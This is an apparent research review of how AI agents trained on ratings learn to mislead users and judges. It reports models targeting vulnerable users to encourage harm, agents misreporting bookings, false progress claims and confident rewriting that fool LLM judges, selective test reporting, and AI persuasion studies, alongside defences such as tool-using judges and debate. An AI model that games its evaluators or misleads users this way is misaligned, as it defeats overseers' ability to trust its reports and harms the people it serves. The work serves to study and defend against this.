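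In the first version of the therapy setting, every user rewarded encouragement, which is unrealistic. Williams and colleagues then made most users independent people who gave sensible feedback, and the rest gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to recognise them from their background information and encouraged harmful behaviour only with them. It could still do this when that information didn't describe them as gullible.

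This makes the problem easy to miss. If 2% of users were vulnerable, an auditor who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none from a vulnerable user. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also showed no difference between the original model and one trained with that share of vulnerable users.

Williams and colleagues then tried two remedies. The first was to mix standard safety data into the training. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up 75% of the total, but it improved the model's scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests. A developer who relied on those tests might conclude that the remedy had worked.

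The second was to have GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. The filter had several versions, including one with a list of principles and one that used harmful conversations as negative examples. Filtering often helped, but no version was best in every setting. In the booking setting, the model stopped lying about bookings and learned to talk users out of travelling, which was harder for the filter to recognise. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter removed much of the harmful material, but the model still became harmful by training on the borderline conversations that were left.

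### Ratings that arrive after the user has acted

The advice setting is the closest to hindsight feedback. A user asks the chatbot whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, for the first time. The user then decides, and what happens next affects how they rate the rest of the conversation. In the simulation, users who go ahead have a good experience and tend to give higher ratings. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead.

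The chatbot doesn't have to misreport anything. The user did smoke and did enjoy it. Hindsight worked in the simulated shop because nothing the chatbot said could give a television 8K resolution. Here the outcome that counts is the user's own satisfaction, which the chatbot can produce by persuading them to try a cigarette.

Waiting longer might or might not help. Some harms take time to appear. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, readers enjoy clickbait at first but later lose trust in the site that serves it, so a system that plans further ahead would learn to avoid clickbait. But a smoker who rates the advice after a year may have health problems, a habit they now defend, or both. Williams and colleagues trained over as many as ten steps and didn't see much more harm than with one or two, but the training was unstable, so we can't infer much from this about what a better method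 would learn.

They call the advice setting unrealistic because most people wouldn't enjoy every bad decision. That is less reassuring given their result with 2% of users, since a model might learn to recognise the few who would. But the users were language models told how to react. The experiments show that training can teach a model to exploit such reactions. They don't show how often real people react this way.

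### Evidence from real users

Research with people has covered parts of this process. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (FAR.AI, 2026) reports that GPT-4o was as effective at raising people's belief in conspiracy theories as at lowering it, and that OpenAI's safeguards did little to prevent this. It is therefore fairly plausible that a system could change Bob's beliefs, at least, in the way Carroll and colleagues imagine.

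The 2025 experiments by Cheng and colleagues come closer to the problem with ratings, because the affirming assistant made people surer of themselves and also earned higher ratings. People may have rated it highly because it changed their minds, or just because they liked its tone. Either way, the assistant might already have changed them by the time a developer asked them again. Neither study trained a model on the ratings of people the model had influenced.

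Having someone other than the user rate the conversation may be part of the remedy. Williams and colleagues note that a model usually knows nothing about the paid annotators who will rate it, so it can't adapt to each of them as it can to users. An annotator who reads a conversation about smoking also hasn't just smoked, so the pleasure of a cigarette doesn't affect the rating. But annotators can still fall for arguments that work on most people, and they know less than Diana does about whether she would welcome a nudge.

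## Records and explanations written by the agent

An annotator who only reads about the cigarette depends on a record of what happened, and so does a model judge. The record of an agent's hour in a web browser may run to hundreds of steps. Each step contains an observation, such as a screenshot or a tool's output, followed by the agent's reasoning and action. The environment produces the observation, and the surrounding software records the action. The agent writes the reasoning, any summary of its work and the final reply.

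Developers of judges disagree about how much of the agent's writing a judge should read. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma et al., 2026) compares two older judges of web agents with its own, the Universal Verifier. WebVoyager reads the screenshots and the final answer, but not a full list of the agent's actions. WebJudge reads every action and a selection of screenshots, but not the final answer, because the agent may have made it up. The Universal Verifier reads the actions, screenshots and final answer, but relies on the screenshots wherever they contradict the agent.

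A web server writes its own log, but an agent may also log a summary of what it did. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that such a summary can differ from what actually ran, so a reward based on it can credit the agent with work it never did.

### Same actions, different reasoning

*Gaming the Judge* (2026) measured how much the agent's writing affects the verdict. It first compared two web agents, both running on GPT-5 mini, on 50 tasks. One was told to report problems plainly, and the other to sound confident and play problems down. They succeeded about equally often, but the judges' verdicts overstated the confident agent's success rate, by 22.9 percentage points when the judge was GPT-4o and by 19.6 when it was GLM-4.1V.

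Those instructions could also have changed what the agents did. The main experiment avoided this by starting from 800 finished trajectories. A model rewrote the reasoning at each step and left the actions and screenshots unchanged. Some rewrites changed only the tone, and others added false statements, for example about progress the agent hadn't made. Nine models acted as judges, and any systematic change in their verdicts had to come from the new text.

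False claims of progress raised the false positive rate, the share of failed runs that a judge accepts, by 20 to 30 points for GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V. GPT-4o's rate rose from about 29% to about 56%. A more confident tone alone typically added 5 to 10 points. Judges that were better at reading images, such as o4-mini, were harder to mislead. Judges that did about equally well on the original records differed a lot in how easily the rewrites misled them, so testing a judge only on ordinary records won't show a developer how robust it is.

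In one trajectory, the user wanted a hotel from 30 March, but the agent clicked on 31 March. Gemini 2.5 Flash, acting as the judge, noticed the mistake when it was given the agent's original reasoning. When the reasoning was changed to claim that the agent had selected the 30th, the judge accepted the run, even though the record of the click was still there. Misreading screenshots doesn't fully explain such errors, because false claims of progress still raised GPT-4o's false positive rate by 17.5 points when written captions replaced the screenshots.

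### What the defences cost

A warning not to trust the agent's reasoning helped some judges more than others. Under false claims of progress, it cut the rise in false positives from 27 points to 18 for GPT-4o and from 7.5 to 3 for o4-mini, but only from 36 to 32 for Pixtral 12B. Giving judges a list of the task's key requirements had less consistent effects. Taking a majority vote over 32 verdicts instead of 4 also helped a little.

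The defences that worked best, strong warnings and removing the reasoning altogether, also lowered recall (the share of successful runs that the judge accepts) by 10 to 20 points. Suppose a judge accepts 80 of 100 successful runs and 56 of 100 failed ones, and a warning lowers these numbers to 65 and 47. The judge has become stricter but no better at telling success from failure, since real successes made up 59% of the accepted runs before the warning and 58% after it.

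Although the agent's reasoning can mislead a judge, removing it lowered recall by up to 13 points even when nobody had tampered with it, probably because a list of clicks is hard to interpret without the agent's account of what they were for.

In these experiments a separate model wrote the misleading text on request, and no agent learned to write it by training against a judge. The results show what a judge would reward, but not how quickly an agent would learn to produce it. Agents already make some false claims without such training. For example, those tested by Smyth and colleagues claimed to have read files they had never opened. *Gaming the Judge* also used only web agents that couldn't alter the sites they visited. Developers could penalise misleading reasoning during training, but doing so creates other problems.

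### A judge that sees only the request and the reply

Hiding the whole record from the judge leaves the agent less text to persuade it with. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) tested what the judge loses as a result. At a simulated customer-support desk, a scripted agent verifies the customer, looks up the order, reads the refund policy, checks eligibility, and then pays the refund or passes the case on. Mohammadi took correct runs, introduced a single fault into each, and replayed the altered steps so that every tool response was genuine. This gave 300 runs known to be faulty, to compare with 100 known to be clean.

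Four of the six kinds of fault leave the final reply unchanged. For example, if the agent pays the right refund without checking eligibility, the customer gets the same message as in a clean run. A judge that sees only the request and the reply cannot detect these faults. A judge running on a 14-billion-parameter model still flagged 34% to 76% of them, depending on the kind, but it would have flagged the clean versions just as often.

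Mohammadi's measure, paired discrimination, corrects for this:

$$\Delta = \text{share of faulty runs flagged} - \text{share of their clean versions flagged}.$$

Suppose there are ten cases, each with a clean run and a faulty run. One judge flags seven of the faulty runs and seven of the clean ones, so $\Delta = 0.7 - 0.7 = 0$, and its flags give no information about which runs are faulty. Another judge catches fewer faults, flagging five of the faulty runs, but it flags none of the clean ones, so $\Delta = 0.5$.

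A second judge used the same model, but saw the whole trajectory and had instructions to check each step:

| Fault | Reply only: flagged | Reply only: $\Delta$ | Every step: flagged | Every step: $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply unchanged, case ends correctly | 43% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Reply unchanged, wrong amount refunded | 73% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Agent stops early | 100% | 0.66 | 96% | 0.96 |
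| Invented promise added to the reply | 50% | 0.16 | 18% | 0.18 |

The reply-only judge flagged 33 of the 100 clean runs, and the step-checking judge flagged none. With a sample of 100, the step-checking judge's true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if only 5% of real cases were faulty, nearly half of its flags would be wrong.

The judge's instructions mattered as well as what it could see. When the judge saw every step but had to rate only the reply, $\Delta$ for the faults that left the reply unchanged was 0.69 instead of 1.00. It still caught every refund that skipped the eligibility check or paid the wrong amount, but only 6 of the 50 runs in which the agent called the wrong tool.

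The last row of the table is the closest to *Gaming the Judge*, because its fault is something the agent wrote. The judge checked the agent's actions far more reliably than its claims about them. In one run, the reply included a false statement that the agent had also cancelled a subscription. The judge found all six steps correct and passed the run with 92% confidence, although no step mentioned a subscription. Mohammadi used four invented sentences. The judge caught one of them every time, and the other three once in 42 attempts.

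Mohammadi also ran 60 episodes with a model driving the agent. A rule-based checker found faults in 13, and the step-checking judge flagged only 6 of those. In the seven it missed, the agent stopped after looking up the order and gave an answer that read like a resolution. These numbers are rough, because the checker can't detect two of the six kinds of fault and the same model was both agent and judge. But the perfect scores in the table came from scripted runs, and a real agent's mistakes often come with text that makes the task look finished.

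### Which parts inform and which persuade

If the agent's prose misleads judges, one remedy is to remove it. Advani tried this with the judges of customer-service runs, none of which could reliably tell false successes from real ones. Removing the agent's closing message raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 0.576 to 0.640, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. Keeping only the user's requests and the tool outputs gave 0.605. GPT-4o also improved slightly under both conditions, but Llama 3.3 did worse without any of the agent's text. Removing persuasive text can help a little, but a judge can still lack the evidence it needs or fail to use the evidence it has.

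An agent's actions can persuade judges too. In a second set of tasks, on a simulated collection of personal apps called AppWorld, judges saw only the agent's calls to the apps and none of its prose. The best score was 0.54. The judges tended to treat long, complicated sequences of calls as a sign of success, even when the agent had only read data. An agent trained on such verdicts could learn to make unnecessary calls to appear successful.

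Very long records also make it easy to miss the one step that matters. *AgentHorizon* (2026), a benchmark for judges of long computer-use tasks, gives the example of a 115-step run in which the agent drew a pentagon when the user had asked for a triangle. Rosset and colleagues handle this by splitting the task into criteria and choosing the most relevant screenshots for each one. The judge writes the criteria before it sees the trajectory, so it can't tailor them to what the agent did. It also scores the run once without the screenshots and once with them, because a claim that earns points only without the screenshots may be made up.

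On human-labelled runs, this judge accepted between 1% and 8% of failures, compared with at least 45% for WebVoyager and 22% for WebJudge. Rosset and colleagues attribute the improvement to the design as a whole, so these figures don't show how much of it came from trusting screenshots over the agent's claims.

Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, keep only part of the agent's reasoning. A model summarises the agent's descriptions of the screen and the actions it took, and discards its plans and diagnoses, which may be mistaken. This removes much of the agent's argument but keeps its descriptions of the screen, and false descriptions misled judges most in *Gaming the Judge*. The method therefore still depends on whether the judge also looks at the screen.

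### Looking at the environment

Sometimes the record doesn't show whether the agent succeeded. τ-bench grades runs by the final database, and *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) points out that a successful run can end with the same polite handover as a failed one. In that work, a judge that read only the conversation called 97% of runs failures, including all 64 successes.

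Screenshots have a similar limit. According to *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), judges of phone agents reject good work when no screen shows the change, such as the deletion of a database entry, and accept failures when a screen resembles the right one. A program that reads the application's state avoids both errors. In *OpenComputer* (2026), such programs agreed with human verdicts on 113 of 120 tasks, while a model judge agreed on 95. But somebody has to write the check for each task, which is difficult when many results are acceptable.

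A more flexible option is to give the judge its own tools, so that it can query the database, open the saved file or click through the settings after the agent has finished. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the same models with and without this access on 516 trajectories, using the F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and misses and has a maximum of 100. Access raised GPT-5 mini's score from 59.0 to 72.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64.5 to 77.3. Letting the judge interact for longer improved its verdicts further, but more reasoning didn't reliably help. That fits the limits of majority voting in *Gaming the Judge*, since thinking more about a misleading record adds no new evidence.

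Checking that a task was done is often easier than doing it. Cui and colleagues give the example of buying a book online, where the agent has to search, order and pay, while the judge only has to open the order page. Their judge starts with the final screenshot and a summary of the agent's actions, goes back to earlier screenshots if those are unclear, and investigates the live system only if it still can't decide. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) reports that read-only checks of this kind raised accuracy on a set of desktop tasks from 84.7% to 92.9%. The weak point of Cui and colleagues' judge is that it can stop early, so an agent that makes its last screen look conclusive may keep the judge from opening the order page.

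### When the judge has the evidence and still defers

Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested whether AI judges stand by their own findings. They gave four models the trajectory and tools for inspecting the environment, then repeated the test with a false note saying that an expert had reviewed the run and reached the opposite verdict. The note overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts. In one database task, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows had moved to the new table but still marked the run as a failure.

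In 67% and 75% of their harmful reversals, the two Claude judges investigated as before, reached the right conclusion in their own words and then deferred to the note. The smaller judges more often stopped investigating too soon or invented evidence.

The agent didn't write these notes, and most of them appeared in the judge's instructions. When Brown and colleagues placed a note inside the trajectory, where an agent could write one, the effect was about half as large. On four of the five datasets, all but a set of programming tasks, notes claiming failure also overturned more verdicts than notes claiming success. An agent seeking a high rating would want to claim success, so its own false report would probably have some influence, but less than the 40% figure suggests.

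A one-line instruction to ignore earlier verdicts lowered harmful reversals by Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 18% to 5%. But it also lowered helpful reversals, where notes led a judge that had been wrong to correct its verdict, from 30% to 12%. About a third of the helpful reversals came from a better investigation, so some of what the instruction removed was useful.

Access to every file of an agent's work may not solve this either, because the agent may have written explanations into those files. In *Singularity-Bench*, Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) also consider existing verification methods unreliable for whole systems that agents build.

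### Training judges to check

All of these defences use models without further training, changing only their prompts or tools. In *VeriCUA*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a judge to choose its own checks and to recognise when it has enough evidence to decide. In one task, each slide of a presentation had to have notes. An untrained judge asked for a comparison of all the slides and never reached a verdict. The trained judge looked for a single slide without notes, which was enough to prove failure.

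The judge receives the agent's actions and latest screenshots, then either gives a verdict or sends a list of open questions to a second model that inspects the live system. The judge's training reward depends on whether its verdict matches the true outcome. Skipping the inspection increases both the reward for a correct verdict and the penalty for a wrong one.

This training helped more than using a larger model. Untrained judges agreed with the true outcomes 68–70% of the time on average across three benchmarks, whether they ran on a four-billion-parameter model or on GPT-5.4. The trained four-billion-parameter judge reached 74%. On desktop tasks, it agreed 74% of the time when it couldn't inspect the system and 82% when it could inspect it twice. An agent trained on its verdicts also improved more than one trained on the untrained judge's. The first agent solved 47.1% of tasks in at least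 one of four attempts, up from 43.9%, while the second solved 45.7%.

This training teaches a judge to find missing evidence, which should leave less room for unsupported claims, but it doesn't specifically teach the judge to resist an agent that is trying to mislead it. The preference for verdicts without inspection could become a weakness, because an agent might learn to produce recordings that don't prompt an inspection. While the agent was training, the judge attempted inspections at a rate of only 4.3%, so it seems to have based most rewards on recorded actions and screenshots.

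Advani trained much simpler detectors on labelled examples to spot telltale words or sequences of calls. On unfamiliar customer-service tasks they scored about 0.83, well above any of the model judges. If people reviewed the 10% of runs that the best detector ranked most suspicious, they would find 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% using the best judge's ranking. The records therefore contained clues that the judges had failed to use. But when Advani rewrote honest admissions of failure in a confident style, both the detectors and the judges changed their verdicts in roughly 20–25% of cases. A detector that has learned how today's agents phrase false claims may fail once training changes the phrasing.

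*Gaming the Judge* suggests training judges on examples of misleading reasoning, or adding a step that compares each claim with the observations, but leaves both to future work. The monitor that Li and colleagues trained alongside an agent comes closer to what is needed, because it keeps adapting as the agent changes. Such a monitor could look up the subscription that the support agent falsely claimed to have cancelled. If the agent instead promised the customer a voucher next week, there would be nothing in the database to check yet, and the monitor would again have to predict whether the promise was true.

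## Facts selected by a persuader

An agent can mislead an evaluator without making a false claim. A monitor that looks up every claim can catch an agent that falsely reports cancelling a subscription. But if an agent runs ten tests on a program it wrote and reports only the three best results, an evaluator who repeats those three tests will get the same results. Economists have studied this kind of selection since the early 1980s, usually with a salesman or a prosecutor as the persuader, and two of their best-known results seem to contradict each other. In one, the persuader ends up revealing everything, while in the other, a judge who understands exactly what the persuader is doing still convicts twice as many defendants as are guilty.

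### Why silence can give a persuader away

Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) describes a salesman who knows several facts about a product and earns a larger commission the more the buyer buys. The salesman can leave facts out but can't misstate them, perhaps because the buyer can check them. Milgrom proves that if the buyer can tell when something is missing, the salesman will disclose everything that matters to the purchase. Sanford Grossman made essentially the same argument at about the same time.

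Suppose an agent's program passes 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of its tests, each equally likely, and the agent can either show the result or keep quiet. If agents always kept quiet, the evaluator would expect 60%, so an agent with 80% or 100% would do better by showing its result. Only agents with 20%, 40% or 60% would then keep quiet. Their average is 40%, so an agent with 60% would show its result too. That lowers the average to 30%, so an agent with 40% would also show its result. Only an agent with 20% would still keep quiet, and the evaluator could infer its result from its silence.

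The general proof is short. Let $x$ be the facts, $r(x)$ the salesman's report and $\theta$ the quality of the product. The salesman could always report everything, so the report they choose must leave the buyer expecting at least as much:

$$\mathbb{E}[\theta \mid r(x)] \ge \mathbb{E}[\theta \mid x] \quad \text{for every } x.$$

But averaged over all the facts the salesman might have had, both sides equal the quality the buyer expected at the start. If the left side were larger for some facts, it would have to be smaller for others, which the inequality rules out. So the two sides are always equal, and the salesman gains nothing by hiding anything.

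The argument fails if the evaluator doesn't know whether the agent has a result to hide. The evaluator can't tell an agent that never ran a test from one that ran it and hid a bad result, as with the empty log in the CUDA example. Suppose half of all agents have no result, and the rest have one that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100. Even if the evaluator is perfectly rational, agents will hide every result below about 41, because the evaluator has to allow for the possibility that an agent who reports nothing has no result.

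How much the evaluator can read also matters. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only $k$ facts, and shows that the salesman can then do best by reporting the $k$ most favourable ones. If each of ten test results is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100, they average 50, but the best three average 82. An evaluator who took those three as typical would overrate the program by 32 points. Milgrom's buyer instead assumes that no unreported fact is better than the worst reported one. This prevents overrating on average, but the buyer still can't tell whether the other seven results were mediocre or terrible.

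*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which people played a simple disclosure game. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news, as the theory predicts, but many receivers weren't sceptical enough about what senders withheld unless they got repeated feedback.

### Choosing what to investigate

Milgrom's salesman starts with a fixed set of facts, but the persuader in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), by Kamenica and Gentzkow, chooses which facts anyone will find out. Their example is a prosecutor who wants a conviction and a judge who wants to be right. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, but must by law report the full results honestly.

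With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone, since each defendant is probably innocent. A perfect investigation leads to convictions in 30% of cases. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and also does so for three in seven of the innocent. Of 100 defendants, it points to guilt for all 30 guilty ones and for

$$70 \times \tfrac{3}{7} = 30$$

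innocent ones. A defendant in this group is exactly 50% likely to be guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict (Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that a judge who is indifferent does what the prosecutor wants). The judge convicts 60% of defendants, knowing that only 30% are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

The judge isn't making a mistake. A rational person's beliefs can go up or down with new evidence, but on average they have to match what the person believed before. Here they fall to 0% in 40% of cases and rise to 50% in the other 60%:

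$$0.4 \times 0 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.3.$$

The investigation still doesn't help the judge, who gets 70 of 100 cases right by following it and would get just as many right by acquitting everyone.

An agent that writes the tests for its own programs is in the prosecutor's position. Suppose 30% of its programs work, and its tests pass all of those and three in seven of the broken ones. An evaluator who accepts any program that is at least 50% likely to work will accept 60 in 100, of which 30 are broken. A stricter evaluator accepts fewer broken programs. If the evaluator initially thinks a program works with probability $p$ and accepts only above a higher threshold $t$, the agent can get at most a share $p/t$ of its programs accepted. With a threshold of 90%, this is 33 in 100, of which about three are broken.

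The two theories reach different results because they make different assumptions:

| | Verifiable disclosure | Bayesian persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| The persuader chooses | Which known facts to reveal | Which facts to find out |
| When | After seeing the facts | Before seeing the result |
| The audience has to know | Whether anything is missing | Which investigation took place |
| What the audience learns | Everything that matters to the decision | Sometimes nothing of use |

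Kamenica and Gentzkow show that letting the prosecutor conceal the result wouldn't change the outcome, as long as the judge knows which investigation took place and can verify whatever the prosecutor reveals. The judge would then take silence as a sign that the result hurt the prosecutor's case, as in Milgrom's model. The judge's scepticism can therefore lead the prosecutor to reveal a result that exists, but it can't provide the result of a better test that nobody ran.

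They also prove that no other way of communicating would get the prosecutor more convictions from a rational judge, so 60% is the maximum. This limit doesn't apply to people who misjudge evidence, and we need experiments to study them.

### What makes AI persuasive

The largest experiments so far are in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues. In three studies, 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models trying to persuade them, and rated it again. The conversations averaged nine minutes and together covered 707 issues. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

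Each model followed one of eight strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values. Presenting a lot of facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was only told to be as persuasive as it could. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people worry about, added less than half a point.

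Another language model checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate overall, but fewer where the models were more persuasive. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share was 62% when the model was told to use information and 78% under the other strategies. Several other comparisons show how the two measures moved:

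| Change to the model | Persuasion (points) | Share of claims that were accurate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model picks the most persuasive reply (Llama) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Imitation of successful conversations (Llama) | +0.3, not significant | +4.9 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Instruction to invent information (Llama) | −0.7, not significant | −2.5 |

The first row is the closest to training an agent on ratings. At each turn, a reward model trained to predict changes of opinion chose among at least 12 possible replies. It had no information about which claims were true, and using it made the conversations more persuasive and slightly less accurate. In the last row, adding more falsehoods didn't increase persuasion, which suggests that falsehoods weren't what persuaded people. A model that tries to produce as many supporting claims as possible may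 run out of true ones.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), by many of the same researchers, compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. They moved listeners by 8.3 points, and the AI moved them by 4.6 points more. Two coaching sessions, in which debaters could practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place, didn't significantly improve their results.

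The AI lost its advantage when the researchers limited it to the debaters' pace, about 50 words and 90 seconds per reply. Its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and it then did only as well as the coached debaters. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners also couldn't tell when a persuader was unreliable, since the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the other side had lied or made things up.

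Shorter reports could reduce the effect of sheer volume, but Milgrom's result for a buyer with limited attention suggests that an agent limited to three facts will report the three that most favor its case. Shorter reports may also be about as persuasive as longer ones. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conversations that reduce belief in conspiracy theories, telling the AI to be concise halved the length of its replies and removed about a third of its claims, without detectably weakening its effect. Forbidding it to use evidence weakened the effect sharply.

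Warning people is another defence, but studies conflict on whether it works. In *Just the Facts*, telling participants that the AI would try to persuade them made no detectable difference, whereas *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that disclosing persuasive intent reduced persuasion. Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge knows the prosecutor's motives from the start and still convicts 60% of defendants, so a warning wouldn't necessarily help even a rational evaluator.

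### Misleading people with true statements

Most of these experiments let the models say false things. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a persuader has to stick to the truth. It is the fuller account of the GPT-4o work that FAR.AI published in January 2026. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and GPT-4o argued for or against it. Fact-checking rated 91% of the theories false, so a rise in belief was nearly always a mistake, which isn't true of a change in political opinion.

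Without restrictions on its claims, GPT-4o raised belief in the theories by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale. When the researchers told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments, clearly false claims fell from 23% to 6% of its claims, and the rise in belief shrank to 4.6 points. The instruction didn't significantly weaken GPT-4o's arguments against the theories, so it gave true beliefs an advantage they had lacked.

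Part of the improvement came from conversations in which GPT-4o failed to argue for the theory, often because the accurate facts it had started to present led it to argue the opposite side. When it did argue for the theory, it kept 64% of its original effect. It could emphasise suggestive facts, leave out context, or put two true statements side by side so that they implied something false. Checking each claim for accuracy would miss most of this.

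After a second conversation that admitted the deception and rebutted the false claims, people believed the theories less than they had at the start. But this kind of correction needs false claims to rebut, and a careful persuader makes few. In the first experiment, people also rated the arguments of the model that misled them higher than those of the model that argued against the theory (4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.8), so a developer who trained on those ratings would have rewarded the misleading model.

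Language models that act as judges may be no safer. Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, found that 12 of 14 models accepted more than 65% of rumours that selected truthful posts suggested but didn't establish.

### One adviser or two

When a persuader leaves out facts, an opponent who knows the same facts could supply them. Researchers test this by comparing consultancy with debate. In consultancy, one model argues for an answer and responds to questions from a weaker judge. In debate, two models argue for opposite answers. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), by Khan and colleagues, assigns each debater an answer and has both argue over several rounds before the judge decides.

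*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises the main early experiments, by Michael and colleagues (2023), Khan and colleagues (2024) and Kenton and colleagues (2024). Judges were less accurate with one adviser than with two when the single adviser had to defend the wrong answer half the time. In the 2023 study, which included some human advisers, many of the judges' errors arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

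Many of these experiments used questions about a passage that the advisers could read and the judge couldn't. The judge may be able to confirm that a quotation is genuine without knowing what the next paragraph says, but an opponent can quote that paragraph. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) attributes debate's advantage in these experiments to the evidence it brings out, and notes that later tests in mathematics, coding and logic found smaller gains. In a mathematics problem, the judge already has all the information and mainly lacks the skill to use it, so an opponent has less to reveal.

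Recchia and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which judges heard from a single adviser. Judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and became less accurate as a result. Khan and colleagues found that in debates, by contrast, more persuasive models led judges to more truthful answers. Training a single adviser to win approval therefore seems to make judges less accurate, while training two opposing advisers may make them more accurate.

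In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged factual claims about COVID-19, on which they already had opinions. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate. With a single adviser, it fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%, but their confidence tended to rise whether they were right or wrong. A developer who asked them how sure they were would have been misled about how much the adviser had helped.

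The comparison can be unfair to the single adviser, though. If it has to defend the wrong answer half the time, a judge who always agrees with it will be right only 50% of the time. A real agent usually picks its own answer. If that answer is right 90% of the time, so is a judge who always agrees, and debate has much less room to improve accuracy. But such a judge never catches the other 10%, which are the cases the evaluator needs to notice in training.

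Debate may also be too demanding for a weak judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two advisers work through their disagreement step by step instead of arguing to win. This raised accuracy by 6.3% on average with the weakest judge, but lowered it by 3.7% and 2.8% with two stronger ones, which could apparently learn more from the conflict. The cooperative format is risky if both advisers are copies of the agent being rated, since they might settle on the same wrong answer.

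Adding an opponent doesn't necessarily make the evidence representative either. In the earlier example of ten test results, a debater who shows the best three and an opponent who shows the worst three give an average of 50, which happens to be right. But suppose a program passes 97 of 100 tests. If one side shows three passes and the other shows three failures, the program looks as if it works half the time. The judge would do better with the total than with either side's selection.

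### From changing opinions to rating work

The persuasion experiments don't measure how often an agent could get failed work accepted. A ten-point change in political opinion isn't a ten-point error, because a reasonable person may change their mind after hearing good arguments. People who rate a hotel booking are judging whether it was made, which they can often check. If rating is their job, they may also be more careful than online survey participants.

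Hackenburg and colleagues also contacted their 2026 participants again five to ten months later, and the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This is reassuring about elections, but a learning algorithm uses the rating the evaluator gave at the time. If the evaluator reconsiders a month later, the agent has already learned from the original rating, and the developer would have to go back and correct it.

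In one respect, evaluators may be easier to mislead than voters. Most people have heard arguments on both sides of immigration policy before a chatbot raises the subject. An evaluator given a large program may know almost nothing about it beyond what the agent chooses to show, and the agent may also have decided which tests to run. Both economic models then apply, and developers can draw a practical step from each.

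Milgrom's result requires an evaluator who can tell when something is missing. A record that the agent can't change would help, as in the CUDA example. If the agent reported three test results, the record would show that there were ten, and the evaluator could read the other seven or mark the agent down for omitting them. Experiments by Jin and colleagues suggest that human evaluators would need practice with feedback before they were suspicious enough of omissions. A developer could also build the penalty for omissions into the score. Penalising only false statements would not address omissions. *Verification Required* (2026), which sets up a persuasion game between two language models, uses such a penalty and notes that it makes lying less attractive than omission and selective disclosure.

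The prosecutor's advantage comes from choosing the investigation, so the remedy is to let someone else choose it. Kamenica and Gentzkow mention a similar example, in which medical journals require researchers to register the design of a trial before enrolling patients. A developer could choose the tests before the agent starts work, or have a separate model write them. This is easy when the agent is making a booking, but hard when it is writing a new kind of program, because the agent may be better than anyone at identifying which tests would expose the program's faults. An opposing model with access to the same files could look for those tests, but it would have to be nearly as capable as the agent to find them.

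## When knowing the result makes judgement worse

An evaluator still has to turn test results into a rating, whoever chooses the tests. Extra evidence can make that rating worse, because people often can't ignore what they know, and agents change their behaviour once they learn what counts towards the rating.

### Why more evidence should help

Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, studied an employer who can't see how hard a worker tries. The employer sees only a result $x$, which depends on the worker's effort $a$ and on luck. Suppose a second signal $y$ becomes available, such as a supervisor's impression. It is worthless if $x$ already contains everything that $y$ could reveal about effort, which means that the probability of seeing both splits into two factors:

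$$f(x,y;a) = g(x,y)\,h(x;a).$$

Effort appears only in $h$, which doesn't involve $y$. Holmstrom proves that in every other case, a contract that uses $y$ can make both the employer and the worker better off, however noisy the signal is. Economists call this the informativeness principle.

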